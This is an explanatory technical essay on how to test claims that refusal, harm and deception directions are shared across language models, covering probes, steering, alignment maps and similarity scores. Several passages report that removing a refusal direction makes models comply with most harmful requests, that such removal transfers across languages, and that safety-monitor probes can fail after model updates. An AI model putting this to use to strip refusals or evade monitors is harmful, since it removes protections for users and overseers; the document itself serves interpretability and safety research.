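# Statistical standards for claiming that a safety-relevant direction is universal across models

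## What would it mean for a direction to be universal?

A large language model converts text into lists of numbers, transforms them repeatedly, and converts the result back into text. Interpretability researchers study the intermediate numbers. Some of these track properties that matter for safety, such as whether a request is harmful or whether the model is about to refuse it. One direction in the space of these numbers is often enough to detect such a property, and shifting the numbers along that direction sometimes changes what the model does.

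Researchers typically find a safety-relevant direction in one model or a handful, and some then call it universal. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) makes the claim in its title, and *Rift* (2026) reports a "universal deception geometry" across model families. Whether the evidence supports such claims is partly a statistical question, but answering it requires first deciding what the claim means. "Universal" has at least four meanings in this literature, and a study can establish one without establishing the others.

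### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its contribution to that vector. The vector at a given layer and token position is an activation. The models studied in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) have activations of between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. An activation is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction is an arrow of length one in that space.

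The most common way to find a direction is the difference in means. Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two harmful requests produce (5, 7) and (3, 5), which average to (4, 6). Two harmless requests produce (2, 1) and (0, 3), which average to (1, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8).

This direction has two uses. The first is to read a new activation, say (4, 4), by multiplying it entry by entry with the direction and adding the results, which gives a score of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.6. The harmful examples average 7.2 and the harmless ones 2.2, so this score is closer to the harmful average. The second use is to change the model's behaviour by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering. For example, adding five times the direction to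 the harmless average (1, 2) gives the harmful average (4, 6). One can also subtract an activation's component along the direction, which makes its score zero.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property, here harm, from a model's activations. Its direction can differ from the difference in means. For example, in a larger sample, the second number might vary more than the first within each group for reasons unrelated to harm, with a variance of 4 rather than 1. If the two numbers vary independently, the Fisher discriminant, a classical probe, divides each entry of the difference by that entry's variance. This turns (3, 4) into (3, 1), a direction about 35 degrees away.

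Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a continuous family of directions running from a discriminant of this kind to the difference in means. They tested each direction for both reading and steering in three models from different developers. For truthfulness and for sentiment, the direction that read the concept best was never the one that steered it best. The best steering direction was closer to the difference in means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. So "the truthfulness direction" is ambiguous even within a single model unless one says whether it is for reading or steering.

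### Refusal as the running example

Most of the debate about universality goes back to Arditi, Obeso and colleagues' *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They studied 13 open chat models in five families from four developers, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they computed differences in mean activation between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at many layers and several token positions, then kept the candidate direction that performed best on separate prompts. Removing that one direction made the model refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, a Gemma model declined on the ground that yoga can be dangerous.

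The size of the effect varied considerably. On 159 test requests, removing the direction raised the share of harmful completions from 7.0% to 79.2% in Qwen 7B. In Llama-2 70B, the share rose from zero to only 4.4% with the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), and to 62.9% without it. The direction's location also varied. The selected layer was 26 of 40 in Llama-2 13B, 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B, and 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B.

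Arditi and colleagues call their work "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how to extract the direction. They leave its meaning open, since it might represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself. They also tested each direction only in the model from which they estimated it, so they did not test whether a direction transfers between models.

### Four claims under one word

A reader who hears that "the refusal direction is universal" might take it in any of these ways:

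1. The recipe claim: the same procedure finds some working direction in every model.
2. The geometry claim: the directions of different models coincide once an alignment map, a function that researchers fit on shared inputs, has brought the models' activations into one space.
3. The function claim: a direction carried from one model into another has the same effect on behaviour there as the target's native direction, the one estimated in the target itself.
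4. The population claim: all this holds for most models of a stated population, including models that nobody has tested.

The 13-model study is good evidence for the recipe claim, but it does not establish the geometry claim. The procedure includes a search, so its success shows only that at least one candidate direction worked in each model, and several quite different ones might have worked too.

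Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, extracted refusal directions from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with three different statistical methods. A single direction was enough to control the refusal of harmful requests in both models, which agrees with the 2024 result, but distinct directions gave comparable control. If one model contains several directions that work about equally well, a recipe that finds a working direction in each of two models may have found different things in them. The recipe claim would then be true even though the geometry claim was false.

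An older finding gives weaker support for the same conclusion. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears, and found that difference directions could detect the trigger. According to Tsatsos, those directions transferred between sleeper agents with different hidden goals on the same base model, but not across base models. If no alignment map was used between the base models, the directions may have failed to transfer only because the models use different coordinates.

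Two models can behave identically but have different harm directions, because they can store the same information in different coordinates. If we build a copy of the two-number model above with its activations rotated by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x), the copy can behave identically, but its harm direction moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6). The cosine between these directions, the usual measure of agreement, is zero. Real models often differ in width as well, and then the cosine is not even defined. The geometry claim therefore always depends on an alignment map between the models, and its truth can depend on how much freedom the map has.

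Even if a map exists and the directions line up, the carried direction may have no effect on the new model's behavior. A model can hold information that its later layers barely use, and a direction that reads this information well will steer the model poorly. In one example, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) carried refusal directions and harm probes from transformers, the standard architecture, into models that move information between tokens by other means. Their strictest map was a rotation, which cannot stretch or reshape the space.

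For the pair Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, the result was strong on every measure. Reading quality is reported as AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly drawn harmless one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. The carried probe reached 1.00, the same as the target's own probe. With the hardest category of prompts held out, the carried probe scored 0.75 and the target's own probe 0.78. Fitting the rotation on mismatched prompts lowered the score to 0.33. Removing the carried direction weakened refusal about as much as removing the target's own direction, while removing a random direction had far less effect.

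In RWKV-6, a recurrent model, the carried probe again detected harm perfectly, scoring 1.00 against 0.43 for a shuffled control, but the effect on behaviour was clearly weaker than in Falcon-Mamba. The probe scores alone would not have revealed this difference between the two models. In the hybrid model Zamba2, the effect was strong at one kind of component and weaker at another.

Sadeghi and Becker found a similar gap in ordinary transformers. Their linear maps, fitted on neutral text, preserved 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance performance. In 11 of the 12 pairings they tested, the transferred steering direction kept a smaller share of its effect than the probe did of its performance. Nine of the 12 pairings were inconclusive by the criteria they had set beforehand, so this is only a tendency. It still shows that a successful probe transfer should not count as evidence for the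 function claim without a separate test of behaviour.

The step from the function claim to the population claim differs from the others because no measurement on the tested models can complete it. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that refusal is "architecture-independent as a representation", but they tested only one recurrent checkpoint, RWKV-6. Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models, a broad set for 2024, but warn that their finding may not extend to larger or proprietary models.

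Averages within a study can hide the same problem. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each activation by its angles to a fixed set of reference examples, which gives every model the same coordinates. Probes transferred between independently trained models kept on average at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, the loss was negligible (96.2 to 95.9, where 50 is chance). On TruthfulQA, the score fell from 89.1 to 72.5, keeping a little under 60% of the above-chance part. Transfer was also weak for some models that performed the task poorly, and it could fail even when a probe trained directly on the target model detected the property well. A claim about a population has to include how often such failures occur and in which models. That requires defining the population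 more precisely than "language models" and counting its independent members.

### Universal across models, or within one?

All four claims concern different models, but the best-known use of "universal" concerns different languages within the same model. Wang and colleagues asked whether a refusal direction estimated from prompts in one language works on prompts in another. They translated a set of English prompts into 13 further languages and tested each language with 572 harmful requests. After they removed the direction estimated from English, compliance with harmful requests rose substantially in every language. Removing directions estimated from German, Chinese or Thai had the same effect, and compliance approached or exceeded 90% across the languages in which the model normally refuses. The directions estimated from different languages were also roughly parallel.

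This result is substantial. It needed no alignment map, because prompts in all 14 languages pass through the same layers and share one set of coordinates. For the same reason, it is not evidence for or against the geometry claim. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in several model families, which shows that each model has its own language-independent direction. They did not set out to test whether the direction in Llama corresponds to the one in Gemma.

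Even within one model, the title limits the claim to "safety-aligned" languages, those in which the model reliably refuses. Yoruba was the exception. Before any intervention, the three models in the baseline comparison complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with less than 10% in English. Adding the English direction reduced Gemma-2-9B's compliance to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. The paper cautions that its findings may not hold for languages with very little training data.

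Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, followed up on that caution with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen2.5-14B, and concluded that universality is "graded rather than binary". Her analysis also accounts for how often the model complied before the intervention. Removing the Belarusian direction raised compliance with harmful requests in Bashkir from 87.9% to 89.5%, so the high final rate mostly reflects the baseline rather than transfer. Ivanova divides the increase by the largest increase possible, (0.895 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879), and gets 0.13. By this measure, the English direction still transferred well to all three languages, while the Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English.

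The Tajik direction is harder to classify. Ivanova counts it among those that fail to affect refusal reliably, and at the layer she used it is nearly at right angles to the English one. Yet removing it raised compliance in Belarusian from about 25% to 72%, an effect of roughly 0.6 on her own scale. Similar geometry and similar effect are separate findings even when the coordinates are shared, since either can occur without the other.

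"Universal" can also mean shared across topics. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, from safety refusals to cases where the model lacks an ability or the request is underspecified, and finds a distinct direction for each. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too much, which the paper attributes to a common core with additions for each category. Wang, Miehling and colleagues found that even five directions used at once did not reliably control refusal on instruction, where a prompt tells the model to decline everything. Researchers who claim that "refusal" has the same direction in two models should therefore specify which kinds of refusal they mean.

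### What depends on the answer

Developers increasingly use probes to monitor a model's activations for signs of harmful requests or deception. Building a probe takes labelled examples and validation, so developers would like to reuse it on the next model. If the direction carries over, much of the validation does too. If it doesn't, the probe still produces scores, but their meaning has changed, and the change may not be visible in the scores themselves. Universality also matters for attacks, because if models share a refusal direction, attackers could use a weakness in one open model as a guide to attacking others.

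The mildest test is whether a direction still works in a successor built from the same starting checkpoint, where the coordinates largely persist and a probe can run unchanged. Even here the evidence is mixed. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested four kinds of frozen safety probe on updated versions of two models. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision, caused a large drop (at least 0.05 in AUROC) in 0.8% to 3.3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, caused one in 43% to 54% of cases. Privacy probes degraded most and refusal probes least. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information had usually survived but the direction had moved.

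Tsatsos reports much better results for probes that detect harmful requests. In the successors of four base models, the direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on the main test set rose or fell by no more than 0.027. Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement with Duan. Duan read six fixed layers at the last token of the prompt, whereas Tsatsos selected the best layer and averaged over the last eight tokens, and a well-chosen layer may be more robust. The two studies also looked at different model updates.

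A stable AUROC also does not guarantee that a monitor will keep working, because a monitor raises an alarm above a set threshold and AUROC depends only on how prompts are ranked. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that 1% of harmless prompts would trigger an alarm, then replaced the model with a public update. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC moved by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases they examined. None of these three studies tested a deception probe, so a developer who wants to reuse one would have to check it on the new model at the threshold it will use in deployment.

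## How can directions in two different models be compared?

A raw cosine between directions from two separately trained models is meaningless, even when the models have the same width. Widths often differ. For example, an activation has 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B.

The rotated copy of the two-number model is one case of a more general transformation that Murphy and Brostow (2026) describe in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. We can replace every activation h at one layer with Mh, where M is any invertible matrix, and build the inverse of M into the weights that read from that layer. The model's outputs stay exactly the same, but its directions change.

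Training the same model with different random seeds can rotate its directions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open model with 512 numbers per activation, that differed only in their random seeds. The rotation that best aligned one copy with another was as far from no rotation as a random rotation would be, to within 0.1%. McCann also trained a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds activations from a learned dictionary of directions, on one copy and applied it to another. It rebuilt the second copy's activations worse than a constant guess would, but after a single rotation it worked almost as well as on the first copy.

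An alignment map has to undo such differences in coordinates, and the choice of map determines which other differences between the models count.

### Finding the best rotation

The strictest common map is a rotation. Researchers run the same prompts through models A and B, record one activation per prompt in each, and look for the rotation that brings the two sets as close together as possible. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which Schönemann solved in 1966. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which uses the method to align languages, sets out the steps:

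1. Centre the data by subtracting each model's average activation.
2. Compute the cross-covariance AᵀB, where each row of A and B is one prompt's centred activation. Its entry in row i and column j is large if number i in model A and number j in model B rise and fall together.
3. Factor this matrix by singular value decomposition (SVD) into a rotation U, a stretch Σ along the axes, and a second rotation Vᵀ. Drop the stretch and keep R = UVᵀ.

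For example, suppose that four prompts have the centred activations (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the two-number model, and therefore (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0) in its rotated copy. The cross-covariance matrix has the rows (0, 8) and (−2, 0). Its stretches are 8 and 2, and setting both to 1 gives a matrix with the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Multiplying a row vector (x, y) by this matrix gives (−y, x), which is the rotation that produced the copy. The matrix maps the original harm direction (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6), the copy's own harm direction, so the cosine between the two models' harm directions rises from 0 before the mapping to 1 after it.

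If the models differ in width, the same method gives a map that preserves lengths and angles within a matched subspace and discards the rest. In this literature, "rotation" usually includes such maps and also allows reflections. Some researchers add a single scale factor for the whole space. Two models then count as the same if the angles and relative distances between prompts are the same in both.

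### Linear maps and shared anchors

An affine map (a linear map plus an offset) is far more permissive. It predicts each number in model B's activation as a weighted sum of all the numbers in model A's, plus a constant: h_B ≈ M h_A + b. Researchers usually fit it by ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. Activations have thousands of numbers, so without the penalty the weights would fit noise.

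A linear map doesn't have to preserve angles. Suppose the directions for harm and refusal are perpendicular in model A and 10 degrees apart in model B. A linear map can carry both directions exactly onto their counterparts, but a rotation can't. A match under a linear map therefore shows that B's activations contain the same information in a form that a linear function of A's can predict, but not that the two models arrange their concepts in the same way. The regression also depends on which model is used to predict the other, and the best map from A to B is generally not the inverse of the best map from B to A.

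Relative representations, the method behind Bakker and Louizos's portable monitors, describe each activation by its cosines with the activations of shared anchor prompts, without fitting a map between models. For example, if two anchors have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activation (3, 4) gets the new coordinates (0.6, 0.8). Rotating the space or scaling it evenly leaves these coordinates unchanged, but doubling the first axis and halving the second changes them to about (0.95, 0.32). The method therefore ignores nearly the same differences between models as fitting a rotation with one scale factor does, although the cosines also depend on where the origin lies, so centring matters.

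The cosines are computed separately in each model, so there is no map between models to overfit. But the cosines are not a linear function of the activation, and a direction in anchor coordinates cannot be added directly back into a running model, so the method suits monitoring better than steering.

### When should a good map exist?

Identifiability theory describes how much a model's internal numbers can vary while its outputs stay the same. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) provides the central result for language models.

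A language model scores each possible next token y by a dot product f(x)·g(y), where f(x) is the final activation for the text x and g(y) is a vector belonging to the token. Comparing each token with a reference token y₀ gives

log [p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

If a second model, with f* and g*, assigns the same probabilities, then f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f*(x)·(g*(y) − g*(y₀)) for every token y. Suppose activations have d numbers, and there are d tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models. Stacking these vectors as rows gives square matrices G and G* with G f(x) = G* f*(x), so f(x) = G⁻¹G* f*(x). The matrix G⁻¹G* is the same for every text, so the two models' activations differ only by a linear map. The theorem's diversity condition is that enough independent tokens exist.

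*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) tested the theorem's prediction on pairs of models trained independently with the same architecture, objective and data. GPT-style models aligned very well under a linear map, as predicted.

Claims about safety-relevant directions usually fall outside these conditions. Llama and Gemma were trained on different data, produce different probabilities, and often differ in width and vocabulary. The proof also concerns the final activation, whereas researchers often find refusal and truthfulness directions in middle layers. The theory makes a linear map plausible in such cases but doesn't guarantee one.

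Murphy and Brostow point out that the normalization in modern language models limits which changes to the activations later layers can undo. The model divides each activation by its length before a layer reads it. A later layer can undo a rotation or an even scaling of its input, but not a stretch along one axis, because the stretch changes the lengths of different activations by different factors. The angles between directions are therefore a real property of each model. Two models could still have different angles, so researchers have to measure whether a rotation is enough to map one model's directions onto the other's.

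Murphy and Brostow tested maps between models using single-word directions, each of which is the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce a given word. They fitted the maps on 6,000 words across 56 directed pairs of language models from different families, then tested them on 300 other words. For each test word, they compared the carried direction's side effects on about 2,500 other words with those of the target model's own direction. In the middle layers, the correlation averaged 0.78 for a rotation and 0.85 for ridge regression. A rotation that also corrected for how widely each model's own directions spread along each axis reached 0.84, so nearly all of ridge regression's advantage came from rescaling axes.

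### Steering vectors and probes transform differently

The right way to apply a linear map to a direction depends on what the direction is for. Suppose the map W takes the first model's activations h to the second model's activations h′ = Wh. Steering the first model replaces h with h + v, which corresponds to Wh + Wv in the second, so the steering vector v becomes Wv.

A probe w has to give the same score in both models, so its new version w′ must satisfy w′·(Wh) = w·h for every activation h. The solution is w′ = W⁻ᵀw, where W⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of W.

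The matrix W = diag(2, 0.5) doubles the first number and halves the second. If the steering vector v and the probe w both start as (1, 1), the steering vector becomes Wv = (2, 0.5) and the probe becomes W⁻ᵀw = (0.5, 2). Their cosine is (1 + 1) / 4.25 ≈ 0.47, so two vectors that were identical are now about 62 degrees apart. The computation is unchanged, and the dot product of the two vectors is 2 before and after. W⁻ᵀ is parallel to W only if W is a rotation, possibly with an even scaling, and in that case the two vectors still point in the same direction.

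A map between models of different widths has no exact inverse, so Sadeghi and Becker fitted one map from model A to model B and another from B to A. They carried steering vectors from A to B with the first map, and probes with the transpose of the second. As a check, they also swapped the two rules. Probes carried into Gemma kept 86% to 91% of the native probe's above-chance performance under the correct rule, and between −10% and 17% under the wrong one. Steering vectors taken from Gemma had 62% to 81% of the native effect under the correct rule, and −13% to 7% under the wrong one. Researchers who used the wrong rule could have concluded that Gemma shares nothing with the other two models.

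Both rules give the same vector when the map is a rotation. The rotation worked about as well as the ridge maps for reading the concepts in 10 of 12 cases. It did clearly worse in the other two, which transferred sentiment to Gemma, keeping 57% and 76% where the ridge maps kept 86% and 91%. Sadeghi and Becker did not test steering with the rotation.

A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the constant b in an affine map cancels when one mapped activation is subtracted from another. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) transferred steering vectors between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, but its published formula adds b to the mapped vector. This adds the same component to every transferred vector and could make vectors for unrelated concepts look alike. The behavioural results were still strong. Whether transferred from the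 smaller model to the larger or the reverse, the refusal vector had about the same effect as the receiving model's own, judged on 15 responses at each steering strength.

### Fitting the map without building in the answer

A flexible map can match unrelated spaces. With 256 prompts and activations of 4,096 numbers, a linear map has 4,096 adjustable weights for each number it predicts, but only 256 values to reproduce. It can usually send every source activation exactly to any chosen target, even after the target prompts are shuffled, so a perfect fit on the fitting prompts is no evidence that the spaces are related.

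Using more prompts doesn't solve the problem if the map is fitted on the same prompts that define the direction. Ordinary least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every linear function of the source activations. Suppose some linear function of those activations equals 1 on all harmful prompts and 0 on all harmless ones. The errors then average to zero within each group, so the map carries A's difference in means exactly onto B's. The cosine between the mapped direction and B's direction is therefore 1 by construction, even if the models share little else. The same holds approximately with a ridge penalty.

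Rotations have less freedom than general linear maps, but they can still align unrelated activations. A few unrelated activations in a high-dimensional space tend to be nearly perpendicular, and any set of perpendicular vectors of equal length can be rotated onto any other such set of the same size. If half the fitting prompts are harmful and half are harmless, the difference between the groups may also dominate the cross-covariance, and the rotation will then mainly align that difference. In the late layers of Murphy and Brostow's models, the Procrustes similarity score was 0.77 for correctly matched words and 0.40 for shuffled ones. But the rotation fitted to shuffled pairs had no predictive value on held-out words, where the correlation was zero or below.

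One result in Bello and colleagues' paper may be a chance fit. They took a dictionary of 16,384 feature directions from each Gemma model and used least squares to predict the smaller model's dictionary from the larger one's. The remaining error had a norm of about 114, which they call small and count as strong evidence for a linear relationship. If each feature vector has length one, as is usual, the smaller model's dictionary has a norm of √16,384 = 128. A regression on 3,584 unrelated columns would explain 3,584/16,384, or 22%, of the squared norm by chance and leave an error norm of about 113.

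Bello and colleagues compared their error with the error from random matrices and found that the random matrices' error was much larger. This comparison is informative only if the matrices' entries have the same scale, but they report only that the matrices have the same dimensions. Their steering results do not depend on this regression.

The remedy is to fit the map on neutral text, without labels for the concept, and to test it on data not used to fit it. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 ordinary texts from Wikipedia and used 3,200 more to choose the ridge penalty. Bello and colleagues fitted theirs on ten million tokens of general text and added chat data for the chat models. They note that Oozeer and colleagues, in concurrent work, trained their map on the same data as the steering vectors.

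Testing a map between models on new concepts is a stronger check than testing it on new prompts about the same concept. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its linear maps generalize across concepts, which makes it less likely that the maps merely reproduce the one contrast they were fitted on.

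A map fitted on neutral text can be less accurate on text about the concept being tested. In Sadeghi and Becker's study, the maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in held-out neutral text but only 13% to 47% in the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A direction may therefore fail to transfer because the map is poor in the region where the concept varies, so with a neutral map, failed transfer is much weaker evidence than successful transfer. For this reason, Sadeghi and Becker decline to conclude for any pair of models that a concept is not shared.

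### Swapping facts between models

The clearest recent evidence for rotations comes from factual recall. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether one model can use another's activation in place of its own. They prompted a recipient model with "The capital of Germany is", which it completes with "Berlin". They then took a donor model's activation at the word "France", mapped it into the recipient's space, and substituted it for the recipient's activation at "Germany". They counted the swap as a success if the recipient then completed the prompt with "Paris".

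Their map subtracts the donor's average activation, applies a Procrustes rotation, scales the result by one number to match the recipient's overall spread, and adds the recipient's average. They applied it to 20 pairs drawn from 12 base models in eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. The 8,800 facts covered 16 relations, such as capitals and authors, and for each pair they used only facts that both models could recall. They fitted each map on fewer than 5,000 facts, chose the layers on a second set, and tested on subjects that appeared in neither set.

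The rotation succeeded in a median of 41% of swaps, with a range of 34% to 46% across pairs. The right baseline is the recipient's own activation for "France", which worked in a median of 55% of swaps. Controls such as random and shuffled rotations reached at most 2.2% in any pair. The best result, 46%, came from GLM-4-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have different developers, so a shared origin cannot explain the transfer. However, Llama-3.1-8B is the donor or recipient in 12 of the 20 pairs.

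More flexible maps seldom did better than the rotation. Ridge regression beat it in one pair and lost in 11, with no significant difference in the other eight. Most of this deficit seems to come from length rather than direction, because the ridge penalty tends to produce activations that are too close to the average. After Cheng and colleagues rescaled the ridge output, it was better in four pairs and worse in three. This near-tie is more relevant for comparing directions, because their length doesn't matter.

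*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports similar results for models that were each trained on a single language. The nearest activation in the other model was the correct match in 0.2% of cases without a map and in 88.7% after a rotation. Affine and neural-network maps reconstructed activations with lower squared error than the rotation but found fewer correct matches, so low reconstruction error is a poor guide to which map finds the right correspondence.

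*Plato's Key* is strong evidence that separately trained models arrange facts in similar ways. It is weaker evidence about any particular direction, because each swap moves a whole activation. The map was also fitted on facts from the same 16 relations as the test facts, so it was not the neutral map that a test of a refusal or deception direction would need.

Trask (2026) goes well beyond the result in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* by saying it shows that neural networks are "converging on the same neurons". A neuron corresponds to a single coordinate, and a rotation mixes all the coordinates. If the models had the same neurons, reordering the coordinates would be enough to align them.

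### Matching the layers

All of these maps connect one layer of A to one layer of B, so researchers must also choose which layers to pair. The most common rule is to match layers by relative depth, which pairs layer 16 of 32 with layer 24 of 48. Sadeghi and Becker chose a point about 44% of the way through each model in advance, while Cheng and colleagues selected the pair of layers that worked best on separate facts. Searching over layers can find better matches, but it also makes a high score more likely to occur by chance.

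Matching layers by relative depth may be a poor way to compare refusal directions. Arditi and colleagues selected layers at very different relative depths in Llama-2 70B and Qwen 72B. This gap does not prove that refusal arises at different depths, because several layers may work about equally well in each model. But comparing only layers at the same relative depth could miss a match between layers at different depths.

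In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) present MATCHA, a method that learns the correspondence between layers instead of assuming it. MATCHA takes the activations of a prompt's last token at every layer of the source model. For each target layer, it computes a weighted average of these activations, with weights that depend on the prompt and sum to one. A projection and a small neural network, both shared by all layers, then convert this average into the target model's activation space. They trained one map for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven chat models from three families, using about 1,000 conversations, and tested the maps on 300 other prompts.

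The learned weights mostly followed relative depth, but each target layer combined several neighbouring source layers. Restricting every target layer to its best source layer made the results much worse, as did using the same weights for every prompt. Between models of similar size, the nearest real activation to the mapped one belonged to the correct prompt in 83% of cases, compared with 73% when the layers were matched by relative depth alone. For mappings from smaller to larger models, the figures were 81% and 69%. The gains were largest between models from different families.

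Sudakov and colleagues also transferred refusal steering, and MATCHA preserved more of the effect than the other alignment methods on all three test sets. This makes it useful for transferring tools between models, but its success is weaker evidence for the geometry claim than the success of a rotation would be. MATCHA's layer weights change with the prompt and its last step is nonlinear, so no single matrix maps a direction from one model to the other, and the same steering vector can become a different vector for every prompt.

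The gains were much smaller for probes. To detect whether a model was about to answer a trivia question incorrectly, Sudakov and colleagues mapped the source's activations into the target's space and applied the target's own probe. The AUROC was 0.66 to 0.69 with MATCHA and 0.65 to 0.66 with relative depth. A method based on optimal transport found the correct prompt in only 3% to 4% of cases, yet its probe AUROC was 0.64 to 0.65, almost the same as with relative depth. Finding the right prompt depends on everything an activation contains, while a linear probe depends on one direction, so a map can be very bad at matching prompts and still work about as well as other maps for probing.

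## What do CKA, RSA and Procrustes scores measure, and can they see one direction?

Researchers often use a single number to describe how similar two models' activations are overall. The best-known such scores are centered kernel alignment (CKA), representational similarity analysis (RSA) and Procrustes similarity. All three depend mostly on the directions along which activations vary most, and a refusal or deception direction may account for very little of the variation. Two models can therefore score close to 1 even if one of them lacks the direction, or close to 0 even if they share it.

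### Three scores for a whole space

CKA, Procrustes similarity and the Procrustes rotation all start from the cross-covariance AᵀB of two models' centred activations on the same prompts. Each singular value of this matrix measures how strongly the two models' activations vary together along one matched pair of directions. Fitting the rotation discards the singular values, but both similarity scores depend on them.

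If σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of AᵀB, and ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, then

linear CKA = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖)

Procrustes similarity = (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖).

The denominators ensure that a model compared with itself scores 1. The main difference is that CKA squares the singular values and Procrustes similarity does not. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) proves that Procrustes similarity is the cosine of the angle that remains between the two sets of activations after the best rotation, even if the models differ in width.

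CKA can also be understood without matching the two models' coordinates. The matrix AAᵀ is a table of dot products between every pair of prompts in model A, and CKA is the cosine between this table and the corresponding one for model B. RSA compares such tables too, but usually fills them with dissimilarities, such as the distance between the activations of two prompts. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes a common version in which the score is the rank correlation between the two tables. If RSA instead uses squared distances, centres both tables and takes the cosine between them, it gives the same number as linear CKA.

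In the two-number model and its rotated copy, the singular values are 8 and 2, ‖AᵀA‖ and ‖BᵀB‖ both equal √68, and ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ both equal √10. CKA is therefore (64 + 4) / 68 = 1, and Procrustes similarity is (8 + 2) / 10 = 1. If the second model instead doubles the first number and halves the second, CKA falls to 0.97 and Procrustes similarity to 0.94. RSA with rank correlation stays at 1, because the stretch changes the distances between the four prompts but not the order of those distances.

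Rotating, reflecting or evenly rescaling one model's activations, or adding the same vector to all of them, doesn't change CKA or Procrustes scores. Whether it changes RSA scores depends on the choice of dissimilarity. Neuroscientists often use one minus the correlation between two activations, which a rotation can change because computing the correlation subtracts the mean of each activation's entries.

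Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores many more differences. It first rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance. Any invertible linear map therefore leaves the score unchanged, and the stretched copy above scores 1. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) reports the main objection to such measures. If activations have at least as many numbers as there are prompts, as with 4,096 numbers per activation and 256 prompts, all models whose activations are linearly independent count as equivalent. Nearest-neighbour overlap, another alternative, compares only which prompts lie closest to each prompt in each model.

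The name "CKA" covers several measures. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) used 12 names to distinguish the variants in five code packages in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, and the variants gave widely different scores for the same pair of datasets. Some of the differences come from the correction for small samples. The ordinary estimator inflates scores when there are few prompts, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes an unbiased version that removes this inflation.

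### Deleting one direction

Suppose a model's activations vary along 110 perpendicular directions. Ten have variance 10, the other hundred have variance 1, and one of the variance-1 directions encodes harm. The variances add up to 200, and their squares add up to 1,100.

Now delete the harm direction from a copy of the model. The copy contains no information about harm, but its scores with the original are

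CKA = 1,099 / √(1,100 × 1,099) = √(1 − 1/1,100) ≈ 0.9995

Procrustes similarity = 199 / √(200 × 199) = √(1 − 1/200) ≈ 0.9975.

In the opposite case, two models share the harm direction and their activations are otherwise uncorrelated. The cross-covariance then has only one nonzero singular value, so CKA is 1/1,100 (about 0.0009) and Procrustes similarity is 1/200 (0.005). So a high global score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared direction.

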